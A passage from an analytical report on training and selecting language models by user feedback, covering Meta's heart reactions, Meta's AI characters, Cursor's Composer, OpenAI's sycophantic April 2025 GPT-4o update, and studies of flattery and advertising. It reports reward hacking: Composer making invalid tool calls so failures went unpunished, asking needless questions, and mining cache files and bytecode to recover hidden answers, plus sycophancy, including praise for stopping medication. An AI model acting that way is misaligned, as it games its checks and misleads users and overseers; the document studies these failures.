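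The goodbyes can explain only a small part of the gain in hearts. If they stayed twice as likely to earn a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by about 2%, but the aggressive model's increase was 28%. Most of the rest probably came from tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Greater accuracy is an unlikely cause, because the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

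Han and colleagues found the problem by reading replies and running a sentiment classifier, and they say this method does not scale. A company that looked only at the rate of hearts would have chosen the aggressive model.

### Engagement as the declared goal

Engagement was the declared goal for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. People use these characters for entertainment and company, so more use is less clearly a problem than it would be for an assistant used to fix spreadsheets. The project provides the longest published record of selecting a language model for engagement, but its results may not carry over to a general assistant.

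Nie and colleagues measured engagement in two ways. "Breadth" is the average share of the test period in which users engaged at all, and "depth" is the average amount of engagement among those who did. Breadth would rise if a character brought more people back, and depth would rise if users sent more messages once they were there.

Selection took place in two loops. During training, raters compared pairs of replies and picked the more engaging one, and their choices provided the main reward. An A/B test then compared each new version with the current one. These are the results for the eight versions released to the public between August 2024 and March 2025. The win rates show how often a reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's. The first is for conversations with the public, and the second is for conversations with staff and contractors.

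| Version | Win rate, public | Win rate, internal | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

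Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions beat the baseline. Seven did so on breadth and seven on depth, but only six improved on both, and some of the gains are small enough to be due to chance. The largest gains, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from different versions.

Engineers designed some of the routes to these gains. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, which raised breadth by 1.7%. Version 10 let the model send pictures without being asked, and together with other changes this added 2.1%. Engineers built this feature deliberately, though from outside it might look like a behavior that emerged from optimization to keep conversations going. They also used the A/B tests to help choose the training method. For example, training on prompts from recent conversations gave 10.6% more depth than training on prompts from older ones.

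### Version 12

Version 12 looked like the best model yet on public conversations, where the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time. On internal conversations, the new replies scored higher only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed.

Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The reward model had learned from a limited set of conversations, and training had pushed the chatbot toward replies unlike those in the set, which the reward model scored unreliably. It is less clear what users disliked. The researchers mention a surge in emoji, but on their internal test prompts, 16.7% of version 12's replies contained emoji, compared with 20.2% of version 10's.

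Afterwards the team treated a win rate above 65% as a warning and aimed for about 60%. Its own figures only weakly support this threshold, since version 11 reached 66.5% and did well, and version 14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth. The gap between the two win rates better distinguishes the failed version 12, where it was 27 points, from version 14, where it was 11. Neither rule has been tested much, because there was only one clear failure.

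### Why some teams keep reactions out of the training reward

Meta's character team used its predictions of user reactions to help choose training examples but decided against using them as the reward in reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues give four reasons.

One problem is that feedback can come late. Users tend to skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a useful clarifying question and give it later, when they get the answer, so a model trained on thumbs-up learns to write long answers instead of asking. Another problem is that people often react at the end of a chat, amid thanks and good wishes, so training on their reactions rewards flattery. Nie and colleagues connect this with the sycophantic ChatGPT update, and the same bias produced the goodbyes.

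The remaining two reasons concern what the predictor learns. Romantic role-play and image requests get positive reactions at very different rates, so a predictor can score well by recognising the kind of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply. It can also use earlier turns to infer the user's mood, which the latest reply did not cause.

*PushGen* (2025) describes a similar decision about a system that writes push notifications for videos. People click much more often on notifications that mention a celebrity or a specific number, so reinforcement learning on clicks could teach the model to include names and numbers that don't match the video. The developers therefore held off on reinforcement learning and used a reward model only to choose among finished notifications. Click rates still rose by 14% on the notifications that the system replaced.

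### From autocomplete to a coding agent

Programming tools have also been tuned on flawed metrics. GitHub's Copilot suggests code as a programmer types, and GitHub first tuned it for acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that programmers accept. GitHub later realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, as its article *The road to better completions* explains.

Suppose programmers accept 40% of suggestions that are 20 characters long and 20% of suggestions that are 300 characters long. The short suggestions are accepted twice as often, but they yield an average of 8 accepted characters per suggestion shown, compared with 60 for the long ones. GitHub also began to count accepted characters that stay in the code. An early round of reinforcement learning then produced overly long completions full of unnecessary comments, so GitHub added a penalty for those.

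Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has taken live training furthest. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company first trained its autocomplete model, Tab, on real use, found the method highly effective, and then used a similar one for Composer, a coding agent. Composer has much more freedom than an autocomplete model. Its second version can edit files, run shell commands and search the web, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

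In each training cycle, the editor records how users respond to Composer's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions, converts the responses into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then runs tests and releases the new version if nothing important has become worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so each version learns mostly from its own behaviour instead of an older version's. Jackson and colleagues think this reduces the risk of over-optimizing.

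In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Response time also fell by 10.3%, which may explain part of the improvement. When Irvine and colleagues added one second of delay to Chai's chatbot, conversations became 3% shorter.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer acts by making tool calls, such as a command to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for failing them.

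The training rule is enough to explain why Composer did this, although Jackson and colleagues write that it did so "deliberately". When a genuine attempt at a hard task failed, training made such attempts less likely, but it left out broken calls and so never made those less likely. Broken calls could therefore take up a growing share of Composer's behaviour on hard tasks without the model planning it. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

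The other fault was that Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made and there was no penalty for code it didn't write. If a kept edit earns one point, a rejected edit loses one, and a question scores zero, then asking is the better choice whenever the user is more likely to reject the edit than keep it. This fault was harder to recognise because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so any single question may look sensible. The company noticed because its monitoring showed the share of responses with edits falling, and it changed the reward.

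Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get work done and will object, so the researchers see each hack as something like a bug report.

That argument is persuasive for faults that annoy users quickly and that the reward records. Broken tool calls annoy users, but Cursor had excluded those cases from the reward, so their annoyance had no effect on training until an engineer changed the rule. Most of the feedback also arrives within an hour of an edit, so a security hole that someone discovers six months later would not count against the version that wrote it.

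Composer's hacks in simulated tasks have been more ingenious. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the company deleted a feature from a codebase and rewarded the model for rebuilding it. The model once found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. On another task, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party library's interface. Cursor caught both hacks with automated monitoring agents. Real users' requests rarely involve a deleted answer that the model could recover, which may be why the live hacks avoided a grade instead.

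### How the three live loops compare

| | Hearts on Meta AI | Meta's characters | Cursor's Composer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Hearts, with a missing heart counted as negative | Raters' comparisons in training, measured use in live tests | Mostly implicit, such as edits kept and dissatisfied follow-ups |
| Speed | One to two days of training per model | A release every three to six weeks | A new version about every five hours |
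| Reach of actions | Replies in a chat | Text and pictures in a chat | File edits, shell commands, web searches |
| Fault | Needless goodbyes | A less engaging version 12 | Broken tool calls, needless questions |
| How the company caught it | Researchers read and counted replies | Live engagement fell and the two win rates diverged | Monitoring showed fewer edits; no account of how it found the broken calls |

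At full speed, Cursor could release more than a hundred versions of Composer in the time between two releases of Meta's characters. Frequent releases give a fault more rounds to grow, but they also mean a correction can reach users the same day. Feeds and assistants do not differ much in how often they are updated, since Taobao also retrains its search suggestions daily.

Composer could run commands on a programmer's computer, but this ability played little part in its faults. In both cases it learned to do less. This is mildly reassuring, though two cases are too few to show that live training always favours inaction. The same training could reinforce a harmful command if users tended to keep the result.

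Version 12 was the only case in which the fault showed up in the metric the company was trying to raise. Heart reactions rose while goodbyes became more common, and a count of kept edits can look good when an agent attempts only easy edits. To find the fault in those two cases, someone had to check a metric that was not part of the goal.

### Users who change what they ask

Live tests have a further weakness, because users change what they ask a model in response to its replies. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that this can lead to reward hacking in an A/B test. As each group's prompts change, the two models eventually answer different kinds of question.

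A warmer model can raise the overall rate of heart reactions just by changing what users talk about. Suppose users leave hearts on 0.3% of replies in emotional chats and 0.05% of replies to practical questions. If 20% of prompts are emotional, the overall rate is 0.1%. If a warmer model leads people to talk about their feelings more, and the emotional share rises to 30%, the overall rate becomes 0.125%. That is a 25% increase, even though the rate for each kind of prompt hasn't changed.

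A shift in the mix of conversations can't fully explain Meta's result, because Han and colleagues also compared the rate of heart reactions within each kind of conversation and found the largest increases in the emotional ones. But their headline figure would include any such shift, which would also be a mild version of Russell's worry about recommenders.

Analysts often discard the first days of a test to let the novelty wear off. *When Both Sides Adapt* warns that this can amplify the effect of changing prompts, because it removes the period when the two groups were still asking similar things. A company can't simply stop users from adapting either, because if a new model is better at only one kind of task, a test won't reveal the improvement until people discover it and start asking for that task.

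### Emergent optimization or overfitting

A model overfits when it learns quirks of its training data or its reward model that don't hold in real use. Its training score rises without improving the live metric, whereas emergent optimization does raise the live metric. Version 12 overfitted, because its reward-model score on public conversations rose while engagement fell.

A habit's growth during training is not enough to show that selection favoured it. Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from the replies before the reward model scored them, so emoji could not affect the reward. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers concluded that the chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

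The goodbyes are a better candidate for emergent optimization. They became more common as the weight on hearts increased, nobody wanted them, and live hearts rose at the same time. The argument for overfitting is that people leave hearts at the end of a chat because the chat went well, so a premature farewell would not prompt one. Someone who types gibberish and gets "bye" for the fourth time is unlikely to leave a heart. On that reading, the goodbyes raised the reward model's score without increasing real hearts, and the warmer tone produced the live gain. Meta could test this by blocking needless farewells in the aggressive model and seeing whether the rate of hearts changes.

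Composer's broken tool calls fit the definition more closely. They raised the measured reward in a way no one intended, so training selected for them, as the recommender precedent predicts. Cursor responded by changing what it rewarded. A sceptic can also fairly describe the episode as an ordinary bug in the handling of training data, which engineers found and fixed. The exploit was crude and, judging by Cursor's account, did little lasting damage.

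A change that users reward is harder to judge when it has no obvious sign such as "bye". Farewells account for less than half of the 28% rise in hearts, and the rest probably came from a more cheerful assistant. Users may have been happy with that change, or they may have been rewarding warmth that made answers less useful, as the lower helpfulness scores suggest. Heart counts cannot distinguish between the two, so Meta would have to show people both kinds of reply and ask which they want, as Milli and colleagues did with tweets.

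## Whether explicit ratings are safer than clicks: the 2025 ChatGPT update and trials with users

Ratings seem safer to optimize than clicks. Someone who clicks on a picture of toenail fungus is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up, and when Milli and colleagues reranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the tweets in the feed expressed less anger. Developers can also choose what people rate, such as an answer's accuracy. They can hire raters, give them written instructions to mark down flattery, and show them conversations in which the raters have no personal stake.

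Most of these advantages apply only to hired raters, though. A user who presses the thumbs-up under a ChatGPT answer may be judging advice about their own life, often moments after reading it and without instructions on what to reward. In April 2025, OpenAI gave these user ratings more influence over ChatGPT.

### The April 2025 update

The update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, reached all users on 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The following week, OpenAI wrote in a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a longer account on 2 May.

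In that longer account, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including ones involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

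Invented scores show how this can happen even if the primary reward stays the same. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 0.2 points more than a flattering one, while the thumbs reward gives the flattering answer 0.6 points more. If thumbs make up a share w of the total weight, candour wins only while

0.2 × (1 − w) > 0.6 × w

which means w must stay below 25%. Now suppose thumbs start at 10% and two separate changes each add ten percentage points. Either change alone brings the share to 20%, and training still favours candour. Both together bring it to 30%, and training favours flattery. A developer who tested the changes one at a time would see nothing wrong.

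The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in the A/B test. Some experienced testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous, for their New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers built many versions of the update, kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

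The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. If the employees are right, people inside the company had identified sycophancy as a problem before the launch.

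Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every chat. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B test results are good, to add tests for sycophancy, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to try some updates on volunteers first.

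OpenAI had already promised in the first post to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This will help only if it measures satisfaction by something other than return visits, since HH reportedly did well on those too.

### What a single incident can show

The incident shows that a company can reward ratings, check the result against more ratings, and still release a model with a fault that its published guidelines discourage. It also meets two of the conditions for emergent optimization, because the flattering version did better on the measures OpenAI was using and OpenAI had not set out to make it flattering.

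It is less certain that training on thumbs ratings produced the flattery. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, but OpenAI's own account attributes the flattery to several changes. The company could have settled the question by retraining the same model without the thumbs reward and comparing the two, but it reported no such comparison.

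The incident also does not isolate the effect of explicit feedback. OpenAI trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it used return visits, a form of implicit feedback, to help choose which version to release. The incident does show that both kinds of feedback can fail to reveal the same fault, as users' ratings and the return rate did here.

### How people rate flattering advice

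Experiments can test whether users generally reward flattery and whether it harms them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models took the user's side. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

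The Decoder describes one exchange about a person who hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top answer on Reddit was that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

The figures exclude many noncommittal answers. On general requests for advice, the researchers counted only answers that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected what the user had done, which left a median of 885 answers per model to 3,027 questions. The preprint of the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), specifies that they tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the model was siding with users too readily months before the April update. The thumbs reward added in that update may have strengthened this tendency, but it cannot have created it.

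The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where the Reddit forum had blamed the person in their position, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns.

After these live chats, people who had talked to the supportive version were 0.49 points less willing to make amends, on a seven-point scale, than people who had talked to the critical one. They also rated the answers they received 0.46 points higher. Across the three experiments, the supportive version reduced willingness to make amends by 10% to 28% and raised quality ratings by 9% to 15%. In the live chats, it also raised people's stated likelihood of using the model again by 13%. A company choosing between the two versions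 by either ratings or intention to return would have picked the supportive one.

Participants often did not realise that the model was flattering them. Many described the supportive version as "objective" or "fair". Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a human lowered their opinion of it, but the reply influenced them just as much.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of these effects. First, the researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They had no neutral version, so criticism may account for part of each difference, and people may dislike an adviser who condemns them. Second, nobody had established that the participants in the live chats were in the wrong, so some of those who decided not to apologise may have had nothing to apologise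 for.

### A comparison with neutral advice

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, supplied the missing comparison by building a neutral adviser from GPT-4o. The model tended to agree with users even without instructions to take sides, so the team used a second pass to remove validating language from each reply.

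Five hundred people chatted briefly with unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging versions, then chose one to continue with. The flattering version still got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than others to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice.

The evidence of harm is weaker when the flattering version is compared with a neutral one. In a separate test with 1,099 people, participants who had a single conversation with the flattering version did not blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral version. This suggests that part of the earlier effect came from the critical version making people more conciliatory. The results don't directly conflict, because Cheng and colleagues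 measured a different outcome, willingness to make amends.

In a longer trial, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of the three versions or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it 12 times in three weeks. People with the flattering version ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with others. The researchers had chosen topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

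### Ratings over several weeks

A thumbs-up records a first impression. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured how such impressions change. The researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B by adding different amounts of a steering vector, a fixed pattern that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, confided and claimed feelings. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

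In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 0–100 scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. People liked the warmer versions less over the month but grew more attached to them, becoming increasingly sad about conversations ending. The researchers found no benefit to anyone's mental or social health.

This result supports using explicit feedback, provided the developer collects it repeatedly. Repeated ratings would have recorded the fading appeal, while a count of return visits might have missed it if attachment kept people coming back. But the warmer versions were still more appealing after a month, so ratings would still have selected them, by a smaller margin. The moderately warm versions scored highest for both appeal and attachment, so a developer who tuned for likeability alone would end up close to the setting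 that made people most attached.

The wording of the question also mattered. When Kirk and colleagues asked how helpful each conversation had been, the warmer versions scored no higher in either the first week or the last. A developer who asked about helpfulness would therefore reward warmth much less than one who asked which assistant people liked. Asking about helpfulness works less well against flattery, because participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study rated the flattering conversations as more helpful.

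### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI studied how much people use a chatbot and how they fare. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

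People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end, socialized less and depended on the chatbot more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The MIT Media Lab describes these links as correlations, not causal effects. Loneliness may lead people to talk to a chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one made people better or worse off overall.

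In the randomized comparison, Fang and colleagues reported slightly less loneliness and dependence among voice users than text users, after adjusting for the time each person spent. But voice made people stay longer, 5.56 and 6.16 minutes a day in the two voice conditions compared with 4.35 for text. Because the treatment changed time spent, adjusting for it can distort the randomized comparison. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

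A metric that adds up minutes gives the most weight to heavy users, who had the worst outcomes. The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.32 minutes a day and the heaviest user for 27.65, so the heaviest user would count more than five times as much as the average participant. One rating per person would count everyone equally, but people can give many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and someone who chats all day has many more chances to do so.

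*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller, preregistered trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial had a good chance of detecting only effects of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, and the drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found was half that size.

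### What users notice

Raters can penalize a fault only if they notice it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of chatbot replies to 34 people. One reply in each pair was neutral, and the other had a manipulative feature. The researchers asked participants whether anything in either reply seemed manipulative or deceptive.

| Feature of the reply | People who noticed, out of 34 |
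|---|---|
| Recommending particular brands unasked | 31 |
| Posing as a licensed professional | 29 |
| Padding the answer to prolong the chat | 19 |
| Excessive flattery | 17 |

Half of the participants missed the flattery, even though, unlike ordinary users, they saw a neutral reply beside it and were asked directly about manipulation. Some participants took compliments for politeness, and some preferred the manipulative reply even after recognising it. In one scenario, the chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication, and a participant found this "heart-warming".

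The sample was small and no participant was over 29, so the exact counts mean little. But the results for brands and flattery differed widely, which suggests that user ratings would discourage crude advertising much more reliably than they would discourage excessive praise.

### Correcting ratings with other signals

Defenders of explicit feedback can reply that developers don't have to rely on ratings alone. In programming, a developer can check users' approval against tests that fail when the code doesn't work. Personal advice has no such test, but the judgement of people outside the conflict can partly substitute for one. A reward based on the Reddit verdicts would have penalised the models each time they sided with someone the forum had blamed.

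OpenAI's experience supports this reply up to a point. OpenAI says its primary signal limited sycophancy until other changes weakened that signal. It could also have tested for sycophancy, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a suitable test in 2022. The failure happened partly because OpenAI didn't measure a known problem.

Outside judgement also has limits. The forum's verdicts reflect its members' norms, and half of Shi and colleagues' participants missed the flattery even though they were outsiders. Although developers commonly train assistants on the preferences of paid raters, the models that Cheng and colleagues tested in 2025 still took the wrong side about half the time. Standard tests can also miss flattery that appears only with certain users, as they did in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

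### How fast the correction was

The other reply is that OpenAI withdrew HH within days, while Facebook took about two years to cut the weight on reshares. This speed is a real advantage against the most extreme flattery, because users can post screenshots of ridiculous answers and a developer can replace one model for everyone at once. For example, when someone jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

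The milder sycophancy lasted longer. OpenAI restored a version from late March, called GG, which had gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company wanted to keep. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG as one of those updates. OpenAI did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August. Some users then complained it was cold, and by October the company was offering a choice of personalities, including a friendly one.

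The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases do not establish how often the chatbot caused a crisis, and HH was available too briefly to explain them all, but they illustrate why average ratings are a poor safeguard for a vulnerable minority. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is too few people to noticeably change an average approval rate, and those whose delusions the chatbot confirms may approve of its responses.

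### Which weaknesses remain

Explicit feedback avoids some of the faults of clicks. People rarely endorse what they looked at out of morbid curiosity. They can say that they are tired of a product they still use, or give an unwanted advertisement a low rating. Developers can also ask them whether something was useful instead of whether they enjoyed it.

But a user's rating still comes from the person the answer is meant to please, usually before the consequences are known. It can therefore reward a false booking confirmation. It can also reward habits that merely accompany satisfaction, as Meta's hearts apparently did with goodbyes. The other person in a quarrel doesn't rate the answer, although they share the harm if the user decides not to apologise. Hired raters can consider that person's side if their instructions tell them to. Whether a rating is safe therefore depends less on whether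 it is explicit than on who gives it, what they know and what the developer asks them.

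## The business record: subscriptions, advertising and the cost of an answer

How a developer earns money affects which user reactions it tries to increase. If subscribers pay a flat monthly fee and every extra hour of chat costs the developer money, it lacks the main reason that companies running feeds had for pursuing engagement.

As a hypothetical example of the incentive, suppose each message costs the company one cent in computing and advertising, if there is any, earns two cents per message.

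| Source of income (illustration) | Left over at 300 messages a month | Left over at 600 messages |
|---|---|---|
| $20 subscription | $17 | $14 |
| $20 subscription and advertising | $23 | $26 |
| Free plan without advertising | −$3 | −$6 |
| Free plan with advertising | $3 | $6 |
| Three cents per message, no monthly fee | $6 | $12 |

With the plain subscription, the company loses $3 when use doubles. Its most profitable customer is one who pays every month and never uses the assistant. With advertising, the company gains from extra use, because each additional message brings in a cent more than it costs.

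*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) cites OpenAI figures of more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and over 50 million consumer subscribers, so only about one user in eighteen paid. Until advertising arrived, a message from any other user only cost OpenAI money, unless it helped persuade that user to subscribe.

### When a subscription still rewards use

People who use an assistant more may also keep paying for it longer. If a subscriber renews with probability r each month, the company can expect 1/(1 − r) monthly payments, so

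expected profit = (monthly fee − monthly cost of messages) / (1 − r)

At 300 messages and a 90% renewal rate, the $20 subscriber is worth $170. Doubling the messages lowers that to $140 if renewal stays the same, but if the heavier use lifts renewal above 91.8%, the subscriber is worth more than $170. Spending another $3 on computing for a free user pays for itself if it raises the user's chance of becoming a $170 subscriber by 1.8 percentage points.

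A renewal test is slower than a click test but still practical. A company would need about 4,000 subscribers in each group and a month to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the renewal rate from 90% to 91.8%.

Like other measures of use, renewal doesn't show why people stay. A subscriber may renew because the assistant saves hours of work or because cancelling would feel like losing a friend. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people grew more attached to warm versions of a model even as they liked them less. A company that used renewal rates to choose between versions of a model could count that attachment as a success.

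### How falling costs weaken the brake

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the cost of a one-cent message fell at that rate, after a year the extra 300 messages would cost 23 cents instead of $3. The renewal rate would then have to rise only from 90% to about 90.1% for the heavier use to pay for itself. The company would still earn nothing directly from use under a subscription, but it would no longer have much reason to discourage heavier use.

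Companies may not let the cost of a message fall that far, though. Epoch AI's figure is for answers of a fixed quality, but developers can spend the savings on stronger models and longer reasoning. An agent that spends an hour writing code also uses far more computing than a one-line reply. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $20 billion and the estimated cost of its computing at over $9 billion, so computing was still a considerable brake that year, at 45 cents or more for every dollar of revenue.

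*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a company that sets the quality, price and amount of advertising for each plan. When computing becomes cheaper, the company improves the service and shows fewer ads to some users. Its total advertising revenue can still rise if costs fall far enough, because a better service makes the remaining ads more valuable. In the model, advertising can also pay for useful service for people who would otherwise get none, and a moderate cap on ads can leave users better off than either a ban or no limit.

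This is a reasonable argument that advertising can benefit users. It can't settle whether advertising encourages harmful optimization, because the model assumes that users know how much they value quality and choose accordingly. It therefore leaves out users who stay for flattery and later regret it.

### Paying by the amount used

Software developers who build on a language model usually pay for the amount of text it processes. OpenAI lists this usage-based access among its sources of income, alongside subscriptions, business contracts and advertising. Under usage-based pricing, the company earns more when the model writes more, whether or not the extra text is useful. If an agent needs three attempts at a job it could have finished in one, the customer may pay for all three.

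But unlike people on a free plan, these customers see a bill and can compare it with a rival's. The protection is weaker when an employer pays for its staff's use and nobody checks whether the agents needed all those attempts.

The incentive can also reverse when a company buys access to a model by the amount used and resells it for a flat monthly fee, because longer answers and repeated attempts then reduce its profit. The same model may therefore serve both this company and another that gains from long answers.

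### What OpenAI has said it measures

OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* in August 2025, six months before ChatGPT carried any advertising. The company said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and wrote, "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." It also introduced break reminders for long sessions and said that, after the April update, it had changed how it used feedback.

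In the same statement, OpenAI said it paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because returning showed that they found ChatGPT useful. It added that people who found ChatGPT helpful would subscribe "for the long haul".

This roughly fits the incentives of a company that charges a flat fee, which has little reason to want long sessions and good reason to want people to come back. OpenAI may sincerely care about its users' time as well, but the statement can't establish that, since the same policy would also save it money. OpenAI also treats return visits as evidence of usefulness, which is open to doubt because the flattering version it withdrew in April had reportedly brought people back more often.

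### Advertising arrives in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced plans for advertising on 16 January 2026, two days after Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February, for logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, which cost $8 a month. The more expensive plans stayed ad-free.

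In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said it would match ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to ads. Someone who asked about recipes might see an ad for meal kits. OpenAI would not show ads to users it believed to be under 18, or near topics such as health, mental health and politics. People on the free plan could opt out of ads by accepting fewer daily messages. This trade fits the illustration, in which advertising covers the cost of a message.

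The business then grew quickly. In May, OpenAI let advertisers buy ads themselves and pay by the click (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*). On 31 August, it reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that advertising had reached an annualized rate of $1 billion and was available in over 40 countries.

By October, ChatGPT ads were running in 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives a total of 83, but adding the 26 new countries to its earlier figure of 63 also makes 89. The same report puts the number of advertisers at more than 100,000, up from 20,000 in late August.

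Advertising was still a small part of OpenAI's income. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. The August advertising rate was 2% of that, although advertising had probably grown by then.

In August, advertising revenue of $1 billion a year, spread across more than a billion weekly users, came to less than a dollar per user a year, or about 8 cents a month. If the average user sent 300 messages a month, advertising earned less than 0.03 cents per message, far below the two cents in the illustration. Many users lived in countries without ads, so the figure must have been higher for those who saw them. Even so, advertising probably did not yet cover the cost of a typical extra message, unless the message cost much less than a cent.

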